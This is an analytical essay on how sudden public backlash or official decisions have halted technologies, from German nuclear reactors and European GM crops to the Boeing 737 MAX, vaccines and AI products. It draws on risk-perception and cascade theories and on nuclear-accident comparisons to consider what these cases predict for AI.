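# How sudden public backlash has halted technologies, and what that predicts for AI

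## What does it mean for public backlash to halt a technology?

On 15 March 2011, four days after an earthquake and tsunami crippled Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed her energy policy and announced that seven of Germany's 17 reactors would go offline, according to DW's *Off the grid* (2011). The shutdown was supposed to last three months, but none of the seven ever ran again.

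Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, a cervical cancer vaccine in Japan and one model of airliner worldwide all went quickly from ordinary use or expected growth to a standstill. Since 2023, the same has happened to several AI products. A halt here means a decision by a government, court, regulator or company that stops a technology's use, sale or expansion. It is sudden if it comes within days or months of the event or change of opinion that prompted it. Backlash is a rapid rise in public hostility that puts pressure on those who can stop a technology. It often fades without causing a halt, and some halts have other causes.

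Most sudden halts follow a trigger event, an accident, revelation or news story after which people demand a halt to the technology. The term comes from the theory of protest, according to *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for lessons about AI. A trigger event need not do much harm, or even involve the technology. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events behind Europe's turn against GM crops, though it rates the disease's relevance to GM crops as low. "Warning shot" is a looser term, and one definition in the catalogue requires a global catastrophe. For AI, it is more useful to define a warning shot as an incident that does harm, short of catastrophe, and might move the public or governments to act.

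### Four kinds of halt

Suspending a product means taking it out of service while leaving open its return. The target is usually narrow, such as a single aircraft type or vaccine. Regulators can move fast because many hold emergency powers for this purpose and customers can often switch to a substitute. When a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A suspension can also become a withdrawal. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, report that most countries that paused the vaccine in March 2021 resumed using it after about a week, but Denmark and Norway never did.

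A moratorium is a halt that its makers declare temporary. It often covers only new approvals or new construction, so existing users lose nothing and it blocks products that nobody has bought yet. A moratorium can also exist without a formal decision. The European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, approved no GM product between October 1998 and May 2003. Applications stalled in the approval procedure, but no formal act suspended approvals, as Wüger (2006) points out in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, and European officials rejected the word "moratorium". A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel based its finding on the result and concluded that there was a de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the summary in USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

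A phase-out is a scheduled closure of installations already in use. The decision can be sudden even when the closures are slow. Germany decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power and switched off its last reactors in April 2023, so it makes sense to date a halt by the decision rather than the last closure. Official labels only partly help to distinguish phase-outs from moratoriums and suspensions. OSW's *Germany’s reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011) distinguishes a freeze on longer operating lives, which Merkel announced on 14 March, from the shutdown of the oldest reactors a day later. The freeze was a moratorium, the shutdown was a suspension, and the eventual result was a phase-out.

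The word "halt" fits less well when regulation and local opposition gradually raise a technology's cost until investors stop building, because nobody has decided to halt the technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* contrasts Italy's outright ban on nuclear power with the United States, where, by its estimate, safety oversight has made plants ten times as expensive to build.

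Backlash can halt a technology by keeping producers from learning to build it more cheaply. Each doubling of total output usually cuts the unit cost by a roughly constant share. If that share is *r*, a unit costs (1 − *r*)ⁿ times its original price after *n* doublings. For example, if *r* were 20 percent, three doublings would bring the cost down to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half. A technology whose output doesn't keep doubling stays expensive, and the high price deters further buyers. Nuclear power followed the usual curve at first but departed from it around 1970, according to AI Impacts, whose writer calls parts of the account speculative.

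People most often mistake a halt for the result of backlash when the technology was already in decline. AI Impacts notes that many planned reactors in the United States had already been abandoned, and safety rules were already tightening, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The accident reinforced that trend, though it is commonly said to have ended American reactor construction. Listing this case as a sudden halt in 1979 overstates both how quickly construction stopped and how much the accident contributed.

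### Five features for comparing cases

Speed is the time from the trigger event to the decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash that Levin (2020) names as the trigger. The measure works less well when hostility builds up without an accident, as it did against GM crops, or when the decision rests on grounds other than the trigger event. Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, ten days after reports of a data breach. But according to CR-online's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the authority based its order on unlawful data collection, missing information for users and the lack of any age check.

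The second feature is scope, meaning what the halt affects in practice, which can differ from what the order says. In June 2013 Japan stopped actively recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancer. The vaccine remained available, but coverage fell from 70–80 percent of eligible girls to under 1 percent within a year (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, 2026). The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A halt is well targeted if, in practice, it stops the source of the danger and little else.

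It matters who decided to halt a technology because technologies differ in their veto points, the offices, such as a town council or a regulator, that can stop a project on their own. Under the European procedure that Wüger describes, a GM product needed a risk assessment, often a weighted vote among governments, and then the written consent of a national authority, which in some cases never came. In such a system, inaction at one stage is enough to block a new technology, but stopping one already in use normally requires an office that has the power to order it and is willing to do so.

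A restart condition is a stated test that, once met, ends the halt. An end date alone does not set such a test. Merkel's three-month nuclear shutdown was to run until 15 June 2011, after which, she said in IndustryWeek's *Germany Shuts Down Seven Reactors Temporarily*, "we will know how to proceed". World Nuclear News' *Billion-euro nuclear shutdown in Germany* (2011) reported that the government ordered safety checks for those months but also put nuclear policy itself up for review, so a reactor could pass its checks and still stay shut. Italy did set restart conditions for ChatGPT. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists what OpenAI had to do by 30 April: publish a clear notice, change the legal basis on which it trained on users' data, let people correct or delete false statements about themselves, and add an age gate. A fuller age-verification system could wait until September. Regulators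 often set restart conditions after the halt has begun. Italy issued its list on 12 April, almost two weeks into the block, and the FAA identified the seven safety issues it wanted fixed only after the 737 MAX was grounded.

How long a halt lasted depends on what counts as its end. The FAA lifted its grounding order after 20 months, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) still required repairs to existing aircraft and new pilot training before any of the planes carried passengers. Japan's health ministry declared its suspension over in November 2021 and resumed active recommendations the following April, according to *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void*; by 2024 coverage had reached 39 percent, about half its old level. The moratorium on GM crops lasted a little over four years by the WTO panel's dates, but AI Impacts describes it as still in force. The official end is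 easier to establish, so most of the lengths below use it.

| Case | Speed | Scope | Who decided | Restart condition | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, Germany, 2011 | 4 days | Suspension of the oldest, then phase-out of all | Federal government, with state premiers | None, only an end date | Permanent |
| Reactors, Italy, 1987 | 18 months | Phase-out of all plants | Voters, by referendum | None | No plant has reopened |
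| Reactors, United States, from about 1970 | Gradual | Slow strangling of new construction | No single decider | None | Decades |
| GM crops, EU, 1999 | No single trigger | Moratorium on new approvals | Five national governments | Rules on labelling and traceability | About 4 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days | Suspension of one aircraft type | Aviation regulators | Design changes and pilot training | 20 months |
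| HPV vaccine, Japan, 2013 | 3 months | Suspension of the official recommendation | Health ministry | No clear test | Almost 9 years |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Europe, 2021 | Days | Suspension in 19 of 28 countries studied | National authorities | Review by the EU medicines agency | About a week |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 10 days | Suspension for users in one country | Data-protection regulator | Written list with a deadline | About 4 weeks |
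| Cruise robotaxis, California, 2023 | 22 days | Suspension of one company's driverless permits | State motor-vehicle regulator | Steps set by the regulator | Driverless service never resumed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 3 days after release | Suspension of two models for all users | US government | None in the order | 19 days for Fable 5 |

Lists of halted technologies, such as AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, leave out the many that met protest and carried on.

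### Public anger and official judgement

A product can be halted because the public is angry, or because officials judge on their own, without any public campaign, that it is dangerous, unlawful or a security risk. The result can look the same, so the difference is easy to miss in a list of dates.

Public anger drove Germany's shutdown. OSW, a Polish think tank, traced it to public unrest, demonstrations and opposition pressure, and dismissed the measures as mainly "a PR trick" ahead of elections. Protests also led to Europe's freeze on GM approvals. Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction* describes how they drove large food retailers to drop GM ingredients from their own brands, after which politicians imposed the moratorium to regain control. The evidence is clearest in Japan, where officials acted against expert advice. The government's own review committee found no safety signal in May 2013,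 but the suspension followed in June. When officials stop a product that their experts have just cleared, public pressure is the most likely explanation.

By contrast, when officials halt a technology, they cite a technical or legal finding, and the halt tends to end when the officials concerned say they are satisfied. Spain's health minister paused the AstraZeneca vaccine "in the interest of caution" (quoted in Jain and Lorgelly), and most of the countries that had paused it resumed using it after the EU medicines agency reported. The order against Fable 5 cited national security. According to Fortune (2026), it ended after two weeks of talks between Anthropic and the government, which the US commerce secretary described on X.

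The line between a halt by public backlash and a halt by officials is not sharp. AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. A cautious official may therefore act early to avoid an outcry, in which case public opinion is part of the cause even if nobody has protested. An official halt also does not necessarily set off a backlash. Jain and Lorgelly found no significant difference in vaccine uptake between countries that paused and countries that did not, though news of the pauses also reached people in the countries that carried on.

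Predicting a halt through public anger requires different evidence from predicting an official halt. Public anger halts a technology when a trigger event is followed by hostility that spreads and lasts, and then someone at a veto point gives way. Forecasters can use polls, protests and election calendars as evidence about each step. An official halt skips most of these steps, but it needs a finding and an office with the power to act on it. Opinion polls would have been a poor guide to the directive that reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the models' release. It would have been more useful to know which emergency powers the government held and what sort of report might lead it to use them.

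The distinction also affects the choice of reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. A class that mixes both routes gives a poor estimate for either. Officials ordered the halts of ChatGPT in Italy, of the robotaxis run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and of Anthropic's two models, so those cases are weak evidence about whether public anger could shut down a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Germany's and Italy's reactors, Europe's GM crops and Japan's HPV vaccine are closer precedents for that. Whether a government would switch off a frontier model for any reason at all is a separate question, and it has been clear since June 2026 that one would.

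## How can public acceptance collapse within weeks?

On 15 March 2011, Merkel ordered seven of Germany's reactors shut. They were no more dangerous than they had been a week before, but the accident at Fukushima had changed opinion about them, or at least the opinions that people voiced and that politicians felt they had to answer. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and political scientists have each explained part of this kind of reversal. Their explanations are mostly compatible, but each implies that forecasters should watch for something different.

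### What people read into an accident

In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that dread and unfamiliarity predict public fear of a technology better than its death toll does. Dread is strongest for hazards that people feel unable to control and that could kill many at once. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both.

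Slovic also wrote about an accident's "signal value", meaning what it leads people to expect next. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, contrasts a train wreck with a small accident at a reactor or a genetic-engineering laboratory. The wreck may kill many people and cause little stir beyond their families and friends, because the public already understands how trains crash. The small accident can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that the experts don't understand the technology or can't control it.

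A sudden loss of public acceptance can be rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that engineers don't really understand a new kind of reactor, and that a minor accident is ten times as likely if they don't. The odds that they don't are 1 to 9 before any accident and 10 to 9 after one, a probability of about 53 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of victims. A train crash shifts the odds much less, because people expect some crashes even on a well-run railway.

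Some events with high signal value hurt nobody. Kasperson and colleagues list a regulator's resignation on grounds of conscience and a dispute among scientists over a health study. They also list attempts at reassurance. When officials compare a contaminant in drinking water with larger risks, some listeners conclude that the officials don't care about the people it will harm.

If signal value were the whole explanation, many people would become alarmed at once, each reasoning alone. Their alarm would be greatest about technologies with short safety records, and convincing evidence that the accident was a fluke would calm it.

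### How news of a risk grows as it travels

Most people learn about technological risks from others. Kasperson and colleagues describe the news as passing through "stations", such as scientists, public agencies, the media, campaign groups and friends. Each station drops some of what it receives, stresses other parts and passes on a changed message. The perceived risk can grow or shrink as the news is passed along, and again when people and institutions respond.

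Four properties of the information matter most. Heavy coverage can frighten people even when it is balanced, because it crowds out other subjects and revives memories of earlier failures. Open disagreement among experts makes the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Drama makes an event easier to remember. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Symbols, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy, influence people faster than arguments do.

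The agency that assesses a risk can be the first to filter what the public hears about it. In 1984, when worry about food and groundwater was intense, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. It concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. As a result, politicians, journalists and the public heard from the start about contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

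Unlike other accounts, this one predicts that damage will spread to products and companies that had no part in the accident, so a halt that comes about this way is likely to be badly targeted. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers at first welcomed the news, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made it. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

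The framework is weaker as a forecasting tool. Kasperson and colleagues call it "fledgling" and leave open whether a full theory could ever predict particular controversies. The same stations also play down serious hazards, and the paper cites smoking and indoor radon, a radioactive gas, as dangers that drew too little public concern. After the fact it is easy to find a newspaper or an agency that amplified a risk, but the framework can't yet predict which risks they will amplify.

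### Taking other people's alarm as evidence

People judge a danger partly by how easily examples of it come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit becomes powerful when people also learn from one another. In their illustration, Ames signals a belief that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but accepts the claim because Ames seems to believe it. Cotton would have dismissed the claim, but takes it seriously once two people believe it. Douglas then agrees without further thought, and Entin decides that so many friends can't be wrong. All five now hold the belief, though perhaps only Ames looked at any evidence.

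Other people join to protect their reputations. They say what seems safe, and listeners count it as one more sincere opinion. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and the activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". Their main example is Lois Gibbs, who lived in a neighbourhood that developers had built beside Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. Gibbs's group once decided to take an adult's and a child's coffin to the state capitol, as "a way of keeping us in the news".

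In 1989 a cascade of this sort turned Americans against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated from unfinished animal tests that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Shops and school canteens dropped apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling it in the United States that year. Kuran and Sunstein consider Alar a minor hazard at most, but acknowledge that others have defended the science behind the alarm.

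For a cascade to happen, most people must know little about the subject, and they must differ in how readily they believe others. If everyone were equally easy to convince, they would all change their minds at once. In a cascade, the less easily persuaded come round only after their neighbours have. Kuran and Sunstein exclude cases where millions of people see the same event and separately conclude that it reveals a danger. Germans who watched the news from Fukushima and drew their own conclusions were therefore not in a cascade, however fast opinion moved.

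The theory is less clear about how long the alarm should last. Kuran and Sunstein expect that a small shock can overturn a shared belief, because the belief may rest on very little information. Yet fear of waste dumps persisted after two federal studies in 1982 found no unusual contamination at Love Canal. In 1987, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this to doubters falling silent, so that newcomers never hear the doubts. That may well be right, but the theory is then consistent with both a short scare and a permanent one, so it is of little help in predicting how long a halt will last.

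### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Opinion can also seem to collapse even when few people have changed their minds. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone but look inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

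Kuran's answer is that people who dislike a regime hide the fact while the opposition looks weak. Let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 for full support of the existing order to 1 for full support of the opposition. Let *S* be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person sides openly with the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

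*F* and *f* are the social rewards of standing with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public stance gets closer to their private view. When *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections start to speak up, which raises *S* again. The most convinced supporters of the old order hold out longest, because they would lose the most satisfaction by pretending to oppose it.

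Some people have more influence than others. In Kuran's model, an army lieutenant in the capital carries more weight than a peasant in a remote region. Large food retailers had this kind of influence in Europe's dispute over GM crops.

The model's distinctive prediction is that private and public opinion differ before the collapse. A secret ballot would reveal hostility that public debate did not, and the trigger event would change what people say far more than what they think. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, points out that Kuran and others applied these ideas to authoritarian states, where people knew little about what others believed. The model is therefore a doubtful fit for the general public in a democracy. A German who disliked nuclear power in 2010 could say so without much risk, and pollsters could count how many agreed.

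The model fits better inside institutions, where dissent can damage a career. After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, signs suggested that officials did not believe terrorists were responsible. Kuran and Sunstein say the officials took the terrorism theory seriously in public because denying it would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after its creation. Some people in the governing party, the ministry and the company that makes a product may likewise have doubts they don't voice, and polls of the public would miss them.

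Collapse is unusual even where people do hide their views. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations of interacting individuals to test Kuran's model, and it treats political cascades as possible but rare.

### How one person can decide the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) took people's preferences as given and studied how they add up to group behavior. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

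If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but no one joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1.

If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by step *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped spread of thresholds around an average of 25. As the standard deviation (how much the thresholds vary) increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

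The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have already made it, such as joining a boycott or calling for a reactor to close. Two countries with almost identical attitudes to a technology could therefore react to the same accident in opposite ways. Afterward, people would probably credit the difference to national character, an inference Granovetter warns against. The timing of a backlash is very hard to forecast because the outcome can depend on a gap in the distribution that ordinary polls, which report averages, would not detect.

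Chance alone can produce the difference. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where thresholds are spread as evenly as in the first crowd. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. Another 14 percent have exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so a single window breaks. Roughly half the crowds drawn from the same city therefore produce no riot.

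It is easier to forecast whether a series of incidents will cause a backlash than whether any single one will. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of growing into a large riot, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A forecaster can therefore tell that ten accidents are much more dangerous to a technology than one, even without knowing which accident will turn the public against it. This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, which may not be true, since people may get used to small accidents or grow more anxious with each one.

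In the simplest version of the model, everyone also sees everyone else and gives them equal weight. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers, the chain reaction usually stopped before reaching all 100 people, and in most versions the most common result was a single rioter. The chain reaction in the simple model is therefore easy to interrupt, which fits the observation that protests often fade without halting a technology.

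### When an issue reaches a new office

An angry public still needs someone with the power to act. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of "punctuated equilibrium" to explain why government policy stays much the same for years and then changes suddenly. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) starts from the observation that most areas of policy are normally stable, but large departures from the past do occur.

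Baumgartner and Jones's 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, explains sudden policy changes through a policy's image (how people portray it) and its venue (the institution with authority over it). As long as the same officials and experts control an issue and describe it favourably, little changes. Critics who fail to persuade them can take the issue to another institution, whose members may see it differently. If that institution takes it up, the issue gains attention, its image can worsen and other institutions may claim a say. In a later volume, they give the example of tobacco in the United States, where most of the action came from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Others copied these theories, and local decisions added up to national change.

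On this account, policy can change suddenly if a new decision-maker takes an interest, even when public opinion has barely moved. None of the theories about public alarm predicts that. Italy's block on ChatGPT fits this account, since a data-protection authority imposed it under privacy law. The practical lesson is to look for offices that could claim authority over a technology but have not yet done so. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) applied the theory to fifty years of British nuclear policy and found both some support for it and weaknesses in it.

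### Hostility that came before the trigger event

In several well-known cases, acceptance had been eroding for years before the trigger event, so cascades alone don't explain the collapse. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, describe an American public that in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter" and two decades later, several years before Three Mile Island, was firmly convinced that it was dangerous. They exaggerate how complete the change was, since polls still showed majority support for new plants until the accident. Support then fell, briefly recovered and fell again. A simple cascade theory doesn't explain the recovery either, because self-reinforcing alarm should not fade and return within months. Renewed news coverage explains the second fall better.

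Kuran and Sunstein report that the EPA had been working on an ambitious law about contaminated sites before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978. They think the publicity was crucial to the law's passage in 1980, and the sequence of events supports them, but the cascade strengthened a concern that officials already had. In Europe, hostility to GM crops grew without any accident that could have started a cascade.

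Vaccine uptake was similar in countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine and countries that didn't, which suggests that alarm from an authoritative source doesn't always spread.

A deeper objection is that the cascade account is too quick to treat public fear as a mistake. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's work on risk, that people's views of risk express their cultural values, and that regulating a risk means taking sides between rival visions of society. If they are right, better information will not end the hostility, and a trigger event will move people mainly in the direction they already leaned. Kuran and Sunstein partly concede this, noting that a cascade can spread through one group without affecting another that distrusts the source.

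One way to test the two views is to see whether alarm weakens when trusted sources correct the facts, as it should if people picked it up from one another but not if it rests on their values. The Alar and Love Canal episodes don't show which view is right, because the corrections came from government agencies that many of the alarmed people already distrusted. Forecasters can use surveys to measure long-standing hostility before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with thresholds or hidden doubts. Those measurements can help identify which technologies a trigger event would put at risk, but not the week in which the event will happen.

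## Why did the same nuclear accidents close reactors in some countries and not in others?

A nuclear accident resembles an experiment on public acceptance, because the same news reaches many countries within days. If some then close reactors and others keep building, the accident alone can't explain the difference. Three accidents allow this comparison: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011.

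### Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-accident at a Californian reactor, opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could leave "an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable". The power company dismisses the incident as a routine malfunction. Twelve days after the film opened, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

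*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes how official statements conflicted on the first day of the accident. A state engineer told reporters that radiation had reached a nearby town, while the operator, Metropolitan Edison, was still saying it had detected none outside the site. The engineer was wrong at the time, though surveys found slightly raised levels a few hours later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, announced "no indication of release off the site" at about the time instruments detected one. A company vice-president spoke of "some minor fuel failure". In a survey of 1,500 households that summer, 60 percent called the company's public statements totally useless, but 57 percent found the NRC's information useful. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed the company for losing its credibility within three days. It also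 found that sources quoted in the news had made more reassuring statements than alarming ones, which counts against the view that alarmist reporting caused the public's fear.

The Three Mile Island accident changed American opinion less than its reputation suggests. Before the accident, people who favoured building more plants led opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. The lead shrank to one point afterwards, recovered to 19 by August, disappeared in the autumn around the time the President's Commission reported, and stood at 12 in January 1980. No more than 20 percent in any poll wanted all plants closed permanently. Answers also depended heavily on the question, so a politician could have claimed public support for either pausing or continuing new construction. At least two-thirds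 approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions were settled, but only about a quarter objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) draws on polling series like those Rosa compiled with Riley Dunlap in 1994. It describes broad support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm majority opposition only after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60 percent of Americans opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour. Gallup, which asks about nuclear energy as a source of electricity rather than about new plants, did not find a majority opposed until 2016, when the figure was 54 percent (Common Dreams, 2016). More people oppose building new reactors than oppose running existing ones, so it is easier to win support for a moratorium on construction than for a phase-out.

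After the accident, the NRC briefly stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. The President's Commission considered calling for a halt to new construction permits, but the proposal fell just short of a majority. President Carter's advisers feared that Edward Kennedy or Jerry Brown would use anti-nuclear feeling against him in the 1980 election. Carter supported the pause but urged the NRC to end it within six months, saying that the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power".

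By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, there was little new construction left to stop. American utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 and only 11 in the four years from 1975 to 1978, by Walker's count. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 and cancelled nine of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) blames mostly economics. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then climbed to about 20 percent, which was ruinous for projects that took a decade to build. About 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979.

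Utilities cancelled the remaining 60 percent after the Three Mile Island accident, and *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The timing gives this argument only limited support. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, utilities cancelled 40 orders in the four years before the accident and 61 from then until about 1985, or roughly ten a year in both periods. Since fewer orders remained after the accident, ten a year was a larger share of them, so the accident probably hastened the end of the fleet's growth.

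After the Three Mile Island accident, opposition to nuclear power rose sharply in Canada and Sweden, changed little in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France, according to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*. In France, 76 percent of people thought the accident serious or catastrophic, and only 13 percent believed that their country was immune, but opposition had been declining since 1977 and the accident did not interrupt the trend. Sweden took the strongest action, holding a referendum in March 1980, after which parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. Ten of the country's twelve reactors were still running in 2010. The historian Arne Kaijser, in a chapter of Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, calls the vote "the referendum that preserved nuclear power".

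### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and its fallout drifted across most of Europe. If people protest in proportion to the harm they suffer, the countries with the most fallout should have had the most protest. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) tested that idea by counting the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper from each of four countries between 1975 and 1989.

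Average radiation doses in the first year after Chernobyl were highest in Austria, Finland and Italy, moderate in West Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, and low in France and the Netherlands. Some places were hit much harder than their national average, including parts of France where radiation reached 400 times its normal level, and in the first weeks nobody could tell which areas would be worst affected. Yet only West Germany had a very large rise in protest. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations. The number of protests rose slightly in France, but attendance did not rise significantly, and protest did not change in the Netherlands.

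West Germany's anti-nuclear movement was already active before the Chernobyl accident. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had opposed that plant since 1984, and within months of Chernobyl they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. State and local governments contradicted the federal government's assurances by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. Lettuces were left in the ground at Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, while officials across the bridge in Strasbourg, France, declared very similar lettuces harmless.

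Opponents of nuclear power in France had almost no way to block it. After Chernobyl, French officials maintained that the radioactive cloud had more or less stopped at the border, and no major party contradicted them. The Socialists had courted the anti-nuclear movement in opposition, but continued the nuclear programme almost unchanged when they took office in 1981. According to Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, earlier French protest was as widespread and intense as protest elsewhere, but there were no courts, parties or local governments that could carry it to policymakers.

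The Dutch and Swiss governments postponed new plants instead. With an election due within weeks, the right-wing Dutch government quickly put off its decision on two new plants, and only a few dozen people attended the anti-nuclear rallies that followed. Switzerland postponed its most disputed project, at Kaiseraugst, that October, and protest subsided there too. A small, early moratorium can apparently weaken a backlash, at least when it covers plants that have not yet been built.

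Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared public opinion with what happened to each country's nuclear plans. In the table, the opponents' lead is the percentage of people who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear energy worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share reached by 1988 |
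|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |

In 1978 the French and Belgians were more hostile to nuclear power than the Italians and Danes, but their countries ended up with far more of it. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that attitudes followed policy, because people came to accept reactors they saw no chance of stopping and took a government's retreat from nuclear power as proof that something was wrong.

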